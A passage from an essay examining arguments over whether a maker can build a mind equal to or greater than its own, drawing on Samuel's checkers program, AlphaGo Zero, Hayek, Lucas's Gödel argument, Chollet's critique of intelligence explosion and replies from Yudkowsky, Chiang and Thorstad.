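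In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name, concluded from the checkers program that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He rejected the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He acknowledged that the checkers machines weighed a rigid list of factors, but people who had played against them reported originality in the machines' tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. He also warned that a machine may act so fast that people understand what it was doing only when it is too late to intervene.

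Samuel disagreed, although his own program was Wiener's example. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reprints extracts from his reply in *Science* that September. A machine has no will, he wrote, and barring a malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion. He had not changed his mind some twenty years later, when he commented on Wiener's papers in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* and wrote of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

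The two men agreed that the program could beat the man who wrote it. They disagreed about whether what follows from a program counts as already "put in". If it does, Samuel is right about any deterministic program, but then the claim that a machine cannot exceed its maker doesn't limit performance, because an author can put in better checkers than he can play. If "put in" means that the author knew the winning moves, Samuel's own results refute him. His argument from rules also applies to people more easily than he allowed. Turing had asked in 1950 how anyone could be certain that his own original work was not simply the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

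### Learning from the rules alone

Samuel's hand-written features make it unclear how much of his program's skill came from him. There is much less doubt with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described it in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). AlphaGo Zero learned without human games or hand-written features of good play. Its input was the positions of the stones over the last few moves and whose turn it was.

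A neural network with random initial weights took this input and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move in self-play, the program used the network to guide 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The moves that this search favoured were usually better than the network's first suggestions. Training then adjusted the weights so that the network's suggestions came closer to the search's choices and its estimates came closer to the results of the games. A better network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. At intervals a new version played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if the new version won more than 55 per cent of them, much as Beta adopted Alpha's scoring.

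After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 out of 100 games against a later version of AlphaGo, which had won 60 straight online games against leading professionals. AlphaGo Zero's team included the professional Fan Hui, who had lost 5–0 to the first AlphaGo in 2015, so even the team's strongest member was much weaker than the program. The program also learned in a different order from human players. It learned ladders, a capturing sequence that beginners learn early, only late in its training.

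The DeepMind team gave its Go program the rules, the fact that the board looks the same when rotated or reflected, and a kind of network that suits grids. Researchers also took decades to find a method that worked. The program could only play Go, so it is not a counterexample to François Chollet's wider claim that no mind has ever designed a general intelligence greater than its own.

Machines have also answered mathematical questions that no person had answered. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro, a language model from OpenAI, with Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, to settle a question of Paul Erdős about when one product of factorials divides another. They produced a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so nobody has to trust the model. Nat Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents the proof for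 human readers. The achievement was modest, because people had to reconstruct what Erdős's loosely worded question meant, and the mathematician Terence Tao noted that similar results with similar proofs already existed. But nobody, including the people who built the two systems, is known to have proved this result before.

### Where a trained system's complexity comes from

Under the inequality on description length, the shortest description of an output is at most roughly as long as the program plus its input. For a trained network, the output is the list of weights, the program is the training code, and the input is the training data and the random seed, a short number from which the computer generates all its "random" choices.

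Samuel's program shows that a gain in skill can take few bits to describe. According to his table, the whole program came to about 7,500 words of 36 bits, or 270,000 bits. The settings that turned extremely poor play into above-average play fit into about 114 bits: about 34 to specify which 16 of the 38 features are in use, 16 for their signs, and 64 for their weights, assuming each could be any of 16 powers of two. In self-play, the program and its starting settings determine those bits, so they add almost nothing to the description length.

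Samuel also tested a version that learned by memorising positions. Its tape held 53,000 of them at just under four words each, or about 7 million bits, more than 25 times the length of the program. Some came from self-play, and others came from published games and from human opponents, several of them masters. The human players' moves added new information from outside. Despite its much longer record, this version was not the stronger player, and Samuel rated it as a better-than-average novice.

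AlphaGo Zero's larger network had about 46 million weights, based on the layers its paper describes, and at 32 bits each they take up about 1.5 billion bits. Suppose the training code and everything it needs to run take 10 megabytes, or 80 million bits, and the random seed takes 64 bits. If the computation is exactly repeatable, the weights' description length is at most about 80 million bits, or about 5 per cent of their stored size, even if they look random. (When training runs on many machines at once, small timing differences also affect the outcome, and a description of that exact run would have to include them.) Nearly all of what makes AlphaGo Zero a better player than its designers came from computation, which the inequality does not count.

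A language model gets much more from its data. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights at 16 bits each and is trained on 10 terabytes of text by a 100-megabyte program. The weights fill 1.6 × 10¹² bits, 2,000 times the length of the program, so the program alone could not account for them unless they were highly compressible. The text, written by millions of authors, contains 8 × 10¹³ bits, which is more than enough.

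Ashby's requirement that variation come from outside the designer is therefore stricter than necessary for a game. A random number generator with a seed typed in by the designer is enough, because the program can use the rules of Go to score any number of attempts, though facts about the world still have to come from outside the designer.

### Whether the goal already contains the answer

People decided what counted as success in each of these systems. Samuel set his program to always treat a piece advantage as good, and he noted that reversing this would make it learn "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose his pieces. William Dembski, a mathematician and advocate of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks have turned this dependence into a general objection. In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009) and *The Search for a Search* (2010), they argue that a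 search succeeds only because somebody has already built information about the target into it.

Dembski and Marks compare the chance p that a blind search finds the target with the chance q that the actual search does. They call the difference in bits, log₂(q/p), active information. If you pick one of 50,000 telephone numbers blindly, p is 1/50,000, while for Ashby's secretary q is 1, so her search has 15.6 bits of active information. They argue that finding a good search requires at least as much information as the search saves.

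A simple version of the proof starts with a collection of search methods whose average chance of success, p, is no better than that of blind guessing. At most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with chance q or more, since otherwise those methods alone would raise the average above p. If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 2, at most one method in 500 is good enough. Finding such a method blindly requires at least about 9 bits of information, which is as much as the method saves in the original search.

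This is sound, and the objection succeeds for some programs. The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated cumulative selection with a program that turned random letters into the line "Methinks it is like a weasel". The program compared every attempt with a stored copy of the line, so it could discover only what its author had typed in.

But the theorem does not require the designer to hold the information. The secretary's 15.6 bits came from the directory, and her employer did not know Green's number. Counting the directory as part of the search adds its information to the total, but the employer still doesn't know the number. Dembski and Marks describe a limit on everything that went into the search taken together, which can include far more information than the designer has.

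A designer can also state a goal without storing the answer. The rules of Go logically determine the best move in every position, just as the axioms of geometry determine its theorems, but nobody can find that move just by reading the rules. Lean can check a proof of Erdős's conjecture without containing one. Saying that the designer of such a test already had the answer repeats the mistake Turing described, of assuming that a person who knows a fact knows all its consequences.

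The theorem also averages over methods as if one were chosen blindly, but engineers choose methods that suit regularities they have seen. Ashby pointed out that when small changes in a design usually have small effects, a searcher can sample a few possibilities and work towards the best. He also noted that stock-breeders improve their animals much faster where this holds. Dembski and Marks would count such a regularity as information and ask where it came from. An engineer gets it from experience of the world. This does not explain why the world has regularities at all, but an explanation would not make a machine any less likely to surpass its designer.

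The objection still partly holds where people cannot state a good test or run it easily. A game of Go has a definite winner and takes little computation to play. Ashby's example of a goal was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. Testing each policy on a real country could take years, and an arrangement might meet all three conditions and still be one that nobody wanted. A search on a model of the country would be faster, but its results could be only as good as the model.

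## Whether a mind must understand itself before it can build its equal

Samuel and the AlphaGo Zero team could leave the search to their programs because a game has a clear winner. A mind looks like a different kind of project. It seems that nobody could put one together without knowing how it works, and a mind may be the one thing that a mind can't fully know. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

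1. To build a mind, the builder must have a complete model of it.
2. No mind can hold a complete model of something as complex as itself.
3. Therefore no mind can build its equal.

Anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion, which also rules out building a superior mind. The argument improves on the bare maker claim by giving a reason for the limit, which is that builders don't understand enough to go further. But the two premises mostly have different defenders. Friedrich Hayek, the economist who tried to prove that a mind cannot model itself, denied that this would stop people from building a mind.

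### Hayek's proof

Hayek's *The Sensory Order* (1952) presents a theory of the mind, first drafted in 1920, that treats the brain as an apparatus that classifies. A nerve impulse gets its meaning from the other impulses it sets off, so two impulses with the same effects belong to the same class. In Hayek's account, explaining something means building a model of it from such classes, and a good model shows how the result would change if one element were different.

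Hayek then argued that anything that classifies must be more complex than the objects it classifies. He measured an object's complexity by the number of headings under which the classifier sorts it, and the classifier's complexity by the number of different responses it can make. Suppose a machine sorts fruit by ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a fruit is ripe. An apple then has a complexity of 10, but a machine that responds differently to every combination of answers has a complexity of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With twenty questions, the apple's complexity is 20 and the machine's is more than a million.

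He thought the gap would be wider still for models, since a model has to show how each element would behave in many situations besides the actual one. As an analogy, he described a calculating machine that can show numbers only up to 999,999,999. It cannot count its own possible operations, because 500,000,000 different pairs of numbers add up to 999,999,999, and nearly as many add up to the number just below it.

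Hayek concluded that no brain can explain its own workings in detail. A more complex brain might explain ours, but it couldn't explain itself either. People can still reach what he called an "explanation of the principle". Most of us have this kind of explanation for clocks. We know how clockwork turns a clock's hands at a steady speed, but couldn't predict exactly how fast a particular clock will run.

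Hayek's proof has a weakness: it measures the object and the apparatus in different units. It counts the object's headings but the apparatus's possible responses. By this measure, a bathroom scale that can show 1,500 weights scores 1,500, while the person standing on it scores 1, because the scale classifies people under a single heading. Yet nobody would conclude that the scale is more complex than the person. Most of the gap disappears if we count the parts on both sides. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 settings between them, exactly the number of responses the fruit sorter needs. The sorter also needs some machinery to set the switches, but it does not need a thousand parts to deal with ten questions.

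Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine is a further difficulty for the premise, because it carries a complete description of its own working parts.

Hayek's argument is stronger when applied to prediction. He argued that a complete account of how the brain pictures the world would have to include a picture of that picture, then a picture of that one, and so on without end. Von Neumann's machine avoids a similar regress by copying its instructions, but people can't predict their own next thought this way, because the predicting is part of what they have to predict.

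Hayek gave the best-known proof of the second premise but rejected the first. He distinguished explaining a brain from building one, and wrote that his result does not exclude the possibility that knowing the brain's principle "might enable us to build a machine fully reproducing the action of the brain" and even predicting what a brain would do. He saw no difference in principle between such a machine and a calculator that solves a problem nobody has solved. In both cases the builders know how the machine works in general, but know in advance only that its results will satisfy certain conditions.

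### Pugh's saying

A popular version of Hayek's claim is that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, "we would be so simple that we couldn't". O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the saying to George Edgin Pugh's 1977 book *The Biological Origin of Human Values*. Pugh opened a chapter with it and credited it to his father, Emerson M. Pugh, adding in a footnote that his father had said it around 1938. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* identifies the father as a physicist.

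No earlier printed source has turned up, so the 1938 date depends on a son's memory some forty years later. Other writers have credited the biologist Lyall Watson, but the earliest matches O'Toole found for him date from 1980. Wikiquote's *Emerson Pugh* attributes the line to a different man, Emerson W. Pugh, an IBM engineer born in 1929, who was about nine in 1938.

The saying assumes that as brains become more complex, the difficulty of understanding them always exceeds their ability to understand. That may be true, but the saying gives no reason for it. The worm *C. elegans* does not understand itself, but people have mapped its wiring in full. Whether a brain at some level of complexity could understand itself depends on how fast the difficulty and the ability grow, and nobody knows how to measure either.

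### One reader and a library

Hayek's argument and Pugh's saying both concern a single brain trying to understand itself. But people study the brain in groups, with instruments, computers and written records, and a group's limits are very different from those of one brain.

An ordinary reader reads stored text at about 200 bits a second. At that rate, the 450-terabyte list of one brain's connections would take about 570,000 years to read. But the list would fit on nineteen 24-terabyte hard disks, and a computer could search it for patterns. Reading the genome at the same rate would take just under a year without sleep, but it would not reveal how the genome produces a brain.

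Understanding a system takes more than storing a description of it, but a group can divide that understanding among its members. No engineer knows every detail of a modern computer chip. One knows how to make the transistors, another knows how to arrange them into circuits that add, and each relies on a short statement of what the other's part does. *Science and The Sensory Order* (2010) extends Hayek's theory of the individual brain to science as a whole, and treats scientific knowledge as more than the sum of what individual scientists contribute. If that is right, the group may be the more complex apparatus that Hayek said could explain a human brain.

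This works well for chips because engineers design them in layers with simple connections between them. Hayek doubted that a mind divides up this way. In his theory, each mental process gets its character from its relations to all the others, so nobody can fully explain one without explaining the rest. A group would find it much harder to divide such a system among its members. Hayek's proof doesn't settle how closely real brains fit this description, which is a question for neuroscience.

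### Gödel's theorem and machines

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued for a limit on machines without measuring complexity. He relied on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

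Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system S that is strong enough for simple arithmetic, a formula G that amounts to "S does not prove this formula". If S proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, which would contradict G. Since S is consistent, it does not prove G. This is what G means, so G is true.

Lucas held that any machine corresponds to a formal system, because it has a definite number of initial assumptions and kinds of operation. For every consistent machine that can do arithmetic, he argued, there is a formula that the machine cannot produce as true, but that a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see is true. He concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent first specifies a machine and Lucas then finds a formula that it cannot produce as true.

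Adding the missing formula to the machine's axioms only produces a new machine with a new missing formula. Lucas showed that the same thing happens if the machine has a rule for adding such formulas endlessly, because Gödel's method also applies to the system that includes the rule.

Turing had already replied in 1950 that people also get questions wrong, and that outwitting one machine does not mean outwitting all of them. Lucas answered that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better, and that a single difference would show they are not the same.

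The philosopher Carl Hempel and the logician Hartley Rogers suggested that a machine could go beyond deduction by adopting an unproved statement as an axiom and dropping it if a contradiction appeared. Lucas replied that if the machine chooses such statements by definite rules, Gödel's method applies again, and if it chooses at random, it is a poor imitation of intelligence. His argument is incomplete, because Gödel's theorem is about systems that never take back a theorem. The statements that a self-correcting machine eventually settles on need not be the theorems of any such system.

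The most damaging reply concerns consistency. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and a system of the usual kind can prove that conditional about itself. To assert G itself, a person has to know that S is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that S, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, but it doesn't follow that people can. Nobody could establish the consistency of a machine as complicated as a brain just by inspecting its design. Lucas saw the problem and wrote, "At best we can say that the machine is consistent, provided we are." People contradict themselves often enough to make their consistency a large assumption.

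Lucas's argument is also hard to combine with Hayek's. Lucas's argument requires a person who can understand the complete specification of any machine proposed as a model of the mind. Hayek denied that a person could do this for a machine as complex as their own brain.

If Lucas is right, however, then for each machine that follows fixed rules, there is at least one arithmetical truth that a human mind can establish and the machine cannot. The machine might still do better at almost everything else. Lucas accepted that people could build machines to reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour and do it better than human minds. He called the question such a machine cannot answer "niggling".

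The limit would also apply equally to a machine built by beings far more intelligent than people, so it does not support the idea that a maker's complexity limits what it can make. And it would not show that people cannot make minds. Lucas (2003), looking back in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, wrote that the argument was meant to show that minds are not Turing machines. He also recalled that his original paper had allowed that people might one day create something of silicon with a mind of its own, as they already create minds by having children.

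### Whether a builder needs a description

In the 1948 lecture that introduced his self-reproducing machine, von Neumann came close to accepting the premise that building a mind requires a complete model. He thought people were unlikely to build machines much more complex than those of his day without a very advanced theory of automata, and he found it inconceivable that they could match the human nervous system without one.

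Von Neumann started from a theorem that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved: a finite network of idealised neurons can produce any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. This answers the objection that some mental function we can describe in this way is beyond any mechanism. He then asked whether people can put all behaviour into words.

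Von Neumann's example was recognising a triangle. A system that identifies triangles with straight sides is easy to describe. But people also recognise triangles with curved sides, with gaps in the sides, or with no outline at all, only a patch of shading. Each case makes the description longer, and exactly what it should cover remains unclear. Recognising triangles is only a tiny part of the general ability to see that one thing looks like another, which he called "visual analogy". He suggested that the simplest complete description of this ability might be the wiring of the brain's visual system.

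He suggested that no program much shorter than a description of the brain's wiring might do the same job, though he had no proof. If he was right, this is a problem for symbolic AI, because a team trying to write out the rules of seeing would have to write something as long as that description. But there could still be other ways to produce such a network. For example, a system trained on images stores its ability to recognise triangles in a large set of weights, without anyone having to write a definition first.

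Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, accepted at a 1961 panel discussion that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, a study of past AI forecasts). But he said that the imitation might run far more slowly than the original, and that whoever sets it up must be able to describe the original "exactly, and in all detail". Nobody could describe the brain this way, because nobody knew its circuits in detail or even how its individual components worked. Two years later he added that even with ten billion circuit elements, people would not know how to connect them.

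Shannon's proviso applies to copying a brain, which he did not think was the only approach. In the same remarks he proposed a different kind of computer for tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages. Its components would work in groups, and no single component would have an easily described function. He expected it to be very hard to invent. Modern neural networks fit his description quite well, except that people supply the layout and the training procedure, and training sets the detailed connections.

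### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

The most developed recent defence of the premise is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) reconstructs their argument as follows. To engineer a machine with human-level intelligence, people would have to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which would take a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves. But the system is complex, and mathematics can't model complex systems well enough for engineering. Therefore nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

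"Complex" has a technical meaning here, from thermodynamics. Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties of complex systems. For example, such systems evolve, and their behaviour depends on context. They are also chaotic, so tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later, and non-ergodic, which means that averages over past behaviour lose information about what the system will do next. A nuclear reactor under control has none of the seven properties, and engineers can predict it, but it becomes a complex system if it goes out of control.

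Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, objects that the argument shows at most a practical impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any *known* type of mathematical model. To show more, they would need to prove that no other type can exist. Rapaport also distinguishes simulating a system, which means giving the same outputs for the same inputs by any method, from emulating it, which also requires going through the same internal steps. He argues that AI needs only simulation, and that an imperfect simulation will do because people vary widely in ability and a machine only has to fall within the human range. A driverless car, for example, does not need a mathematical proof of safety, since human drivers have accidents too.

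Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never assumed the emulation must be perfect. In their view, people cannot adequately model a complex system at any level of exactness. They gave the example of a parrot that meets a new situation while looking for food and deals with it at once, without trial and error. Nobody knows how the parrot does this, let alone how people produce intelligent speech. They also denied that better mathematics would help. They argued that mathematics describes only regularities, and traced this limitation to the biological basis of human mathematical ability.

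The reply answers Rapaport's point about perfection, but it doesn't show that building a mind requires modelling one. Landgrebe and Smith hold that engineers can build a device that meets given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave. Yet in the same reply they acknowledge that tests of a machine need not be mathematical, and point out that no mathematical model exists for how tyres slow a car through friction. Manufacturers make reliable tyres anyway, by trying out designs and keeping those that pass.

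### Building without understanding

Selective breeding is the oldest large-scale case of this. Farmers in Mexico turned teosinte, a wild grass with a few hard kernels, into maize thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. They only had to recognise better plants and save their seeds, which they could do without a model of how a plant grows.

A defender of the premise can answer that breeders don't build anything, because they only adjust a living organism that already works, and evolution did the hard part. This is a fair answer for maize, but not for neural networks, which start with random weights. Engineers understand the layout and the training rule, but when training ends they do not know what most of the weights do.

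Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study trained networks to find out how they work. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps behind particular answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the AI company Anthropic's smaller language models. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. The model could add without being able to report how it did so. When the researchers asked, it described the school method of carrying the one. The tracing method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and those accounts covered only part of what the network was doing. Anthropic had built and sold the model before anyone understood even this much about how it worked.

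*Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point against Landgrebe and Smith, and adds the internet and the global economy as examples of complex systems that people created without being able to model them accurately. A commenter replied that this misses Landgrebe and Smith's argument, which is that training works only if the training data resemble the situations the network will later face. On this view, human life keeps producing new situations, so no data set can represent it, and this limits what training can achieve whether or not anybody understands the result.

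The commenter's objection is serious, but it replaces the original premise about a builder's self-knowledge with one about what a machine can learn from examples. It applies less to systems that produce their own experience, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself, although the world outside a game is much harder to practise in. The commenter also thought that an approximate model of human intelligence might be enough to help people create something more intelligent.

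Landgrebe and Smith mention that having children is one way to create intelligence without mathematics that certainly works. Parents produce minds equal to their own, and sometimes better, without a model of a mind. Anyone who still concludes that no mind can build its equal has to say that growing a mind doesn't count as building one. The argument then applies only to assembling a mind piece by piece from a full specification, and a team that trains a network doesn't do that.

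Such a team is in the position Hayek described for the makers of a calculating machine. It knows the principle, and it knows that the network passes the tests it has been given. The team has to discover afterwards how the network will behave in situations the tests leave out.

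## The argument that nobody has ever designed a greater intelligence

François Chollet, who wrote the popular neural-network library Keras, argued from the historical record, whereas Hayek and Lucas looked for proofs of what minds and machines cannot do. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he pointed out that of the billions of human brains that have existed, none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) quotes the passage, in which he calls this "a purely empirical statement". He reasoned that if one person could do it in one lifetime, somebody would have done it by now.

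Chollet wrote that civilisation as a whole might produce superhuman AI over a very long time, with the help of books, mathematics, computers and the internet, which he counted as intelligence outside the brain. But he held that this AI could not then develop something greater than itself, "no more than any of us can". He expected it to be one more contributor to civilisation, which would go on improving AI at a roughly steady pace.

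### Good's intelligence explosion

Chollet was arguing against an idea that the British statistician I. J. Good published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. But Good thought people would have to understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they could design the first one.

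Good's definition compares the machine with individuals, but it takes thousands of people to design a modern computer chip or AI system, using tools that thousands of others made. A machine could therefore be better at design than any individual but worse than the organisation that built it. Chollet uses this difference in his argument. For Good's conclusion to follow, the machine has to match the whole group, either because it is far better than any one member or because many copies of it can work together.

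### What a record of failure can show

A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Chollet's essay, objected that Chollet's inference would count equally against solving any unsolved problem. In 1900, for example, someone could have used it to argue that people cannot build aeroplanes.

A record of failures still counts for something, and Laplace's rule of succession gives one way to work out how much. Suppose that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of this chance are equally likely at the outset. After n failures and no successes, the probability that the next m attempts also fail is

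(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If 100 billion brains have failed to design a greater intelligence, the probability that the next 10 billion will all fail is about 91 per cent. That leaves a 9 per cent chance that at least one will do what Chollet said a single brain cannot. But most of those 100 billion people never tried, and nearly all of them lived before there were computers. If only 100,000 people have made a serious attempt, the probability that the next 100,000 will all fail is about one half. The answer depends heavily on what counts as an attempt, and the record isn't enough to decide that.

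The assumption that all attempts are alike also conflicts with the rest of Chollet's essay. He argued that a person's surroundings limit what their brain can do, and gave the example of a gifted person 10,000 years ago who never learned to read and whose language had fewer than 5,000 words. If he was right, that person's failure to design an AI is poor evidence about whether somebody with a data centre could design one. Chollet could answer that the data centre and the people who built it would then deserve the credit. This is true, but jet engines keep improving even though nobody builds one alone. As he accepted, his point about single brains puts no limit on what groups can build. The point matters only if a future AI would be as limited as a single person.

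### Chimpanzees and geniuses

Chollet argued that if problem-solving ability depended mainly on the brain, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and gain extraordinary control over their circumstances. They don't, so he expected an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in today's world, to do no better than a smart person.

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people are too similar for their differences to show what a much better brain could do. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster, and it could not have contained much complex machinery that other people lack. If an ability needs ten inherited parts, and half the population has each part, only about one person in a thousand has all ten.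 That is too rare for natural selection to build up the combination, so nearly everyone must share the brain's complex machinery.

Yudkowsky compared species to illustrate a larger difference in intelligence. The smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, but humans have walked on the Moon. An argument that limits intelligence to the best examples so far would also have ruled out humans surpassing chimpanzees.

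Chollet credits much of the human advantage to culture, and describes a smart human raised in the jungle as "but a hairless ape". Culture clearly matters, but chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to talk or do science, so the human advantage also depends on a brain that can absorb the culture. The comparison shows that a difference in brains can have enormous effects, but not that engineers can produce another difference as large.

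Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the real world is not a random choice from all possible worlds. If a coin has landed heads a thousand times, heads is the better bet for the next toss, though it would not be in a world without patterns. A method that exploits such patterns can work on a very wide range of real problems, and its failure in worlds without them doesn't matter because the real world has them.

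Even if brains matter, an AI might still fall short of a whole civilisation. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which in three days of self-play surpassed everything people had learned about Go. He also pointed to a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online under the guidance of four chess masters. Human groups evidently combine their abilities inefficiently. However, both examples are games, which produce a clear result quickly. An AI that designs other AIs would have to train and test its designs, which can be slow and expensive. Kasparov also relied on civilisation, since he had learned from generations of earlier players.

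Yudkowsky did not think it mattered whether an AI was one agent or a hundred. This is a strong reply to Chollet because a company can run thousands of copies of a trained model at once. Unlike a single person, a "single AI" can therefore be a workforce.

### Evolution as a maker

Evolution has no mind and no understanding of what one is, yet over roughly four billion years its process of copying errors and selection led from single cells to human brains. This refutes any version of the maker claim that requires the maker to be at least as intelligent as the product.

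The example of evolution does not directly refute Chollet, whose claim was about what one brain can design in one lifetime. Evolution used huge populations over a very long time, which makes it more like the civilisation that he thought might succeed. Its success also doesn't show that it was likely to succeed, because any species that asks how probable its own evolution was must live on a planet where it happened, even if the same process fails almost everywhere else.

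But evolution does undermine the most worrying explanation for Chollet's record, that a maker can't produce an intelligence greater than its own. People may have failed for more ordinary reasons, such as too few trials or too little time, and engineers can do something about both. Yudkowsky added that evolution can reach a design only through a series of small changes. People build skyscrapers and cars, but no animal has steel bones or wheels for limbs. Engineers may likewise find routes to intelligence that evolution couldn't take. However, evolution tested its designs by letting whole animals live and die in the real world, and engineers have no equally thorough test of general intelligence.

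### Whether the gains grow or shrink

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang reached a conclusion close to Chollet's in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, an essay in The New Yorker of 31 March 2021. He argued that recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps bring about the next, happens at the level of civilisation rather than the individual. De Vries mostly accepts this view in *Until Its Time Comes*. According to The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, Chiang compared the idea of an intelligence explosion to the ontological argument, which tries to derive God's existence from a definition of God. The comparison counts against part of Good's argument, because defining a machine as better than people at design doesn't show that anyone can build it.

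Chiang imagined a person with an IQ of 300 who works out how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350, and saw no reason to believe that intelligence works this way. He also doubted that faster hardware would be enough. He argued that running a program as capable as an average programmer at 100 times the speed for a year would be like locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with one programming task.

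cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, replied that a step from 300 to 301 is much easier to imagine, and that fifty such steps reach 350. The same reply pointed out that developers already improve AI systems by adding computing power, without understanding the networks that result.

Fifty steps is the right number only if every gain is the same size. If each gain is half the one before, the gains are 1 + ½ + ¼ + … and the total never passes 302. If each gain is 10 per cent larger than the one before, 19 steps are enough to pass 350. Good's explosion therefore depends on whether an improvement in designers makes the next improvement larger or smaller, and on how long each improvement takes.

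Chollet argued that science already improves itself, because its discoveries help scientists make more discoveries, but that its progress is still roughly linear. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with him that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people have had so much influence. But he thought that scientific progress has been accelerating, because scientists use the products of earlier science. Physicists use computer simulations, for example, and engineers use quantum physics to build new computers. Barak also thought that simulating a large population of average people at high speed would accelerate discovery.

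In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad presents the most detailed case for shrinking gains. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and questions only how fast it could grow from there. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and grows without limit as the time approaches 18 months. Thorstad argues that such an unusual prediction needs unusually strong evidence.

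Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad expects artificial researchers to face the same decline, because he thinks it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

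The chip industry kept up its pace by expanding its research effort about eighteenfold. Thorstad considers such growth unsustainable, and it probably is with human researchers, who take decades to raise and train. An AI company can add artificial researchers by copying a program. Its research effort might therefore grow faster than productivity falls, at least until the company runs short of computing power.

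A single bottleneck can also hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of a task takes no time and the rest takes as long as before, the task goes only ten times faster. The slow part may be building chip factories and power stations. Stinson, in *Raising an AI Teenager*, argues that a self-improving AI would need practical and social skills as well as programming ability, because it would depend on mines, factories and the cooperation of people. Those skills would have to improve at every step too.

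Thorstad also cites a survey which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. The significance of a linear gain depends on the scale. On the Elo scale, which rates players of both games, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected score relative to the opponent's by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

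The philosopher David Chalmers argued that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As an example, he said that a relatively small difference in intelligence between Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is evidence about only one moment, early in the history of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.

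None of Thorstad's doubts supports the claim that an AI cannot design its superior. Gains can shrink at every step and still be gains.

### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, so there is some evidence about the size of the gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. Anthropic measured this itself, and more code does not necessarily mean better models. The company also acknowledged that no AI system could yet design and develop its successor on its own.

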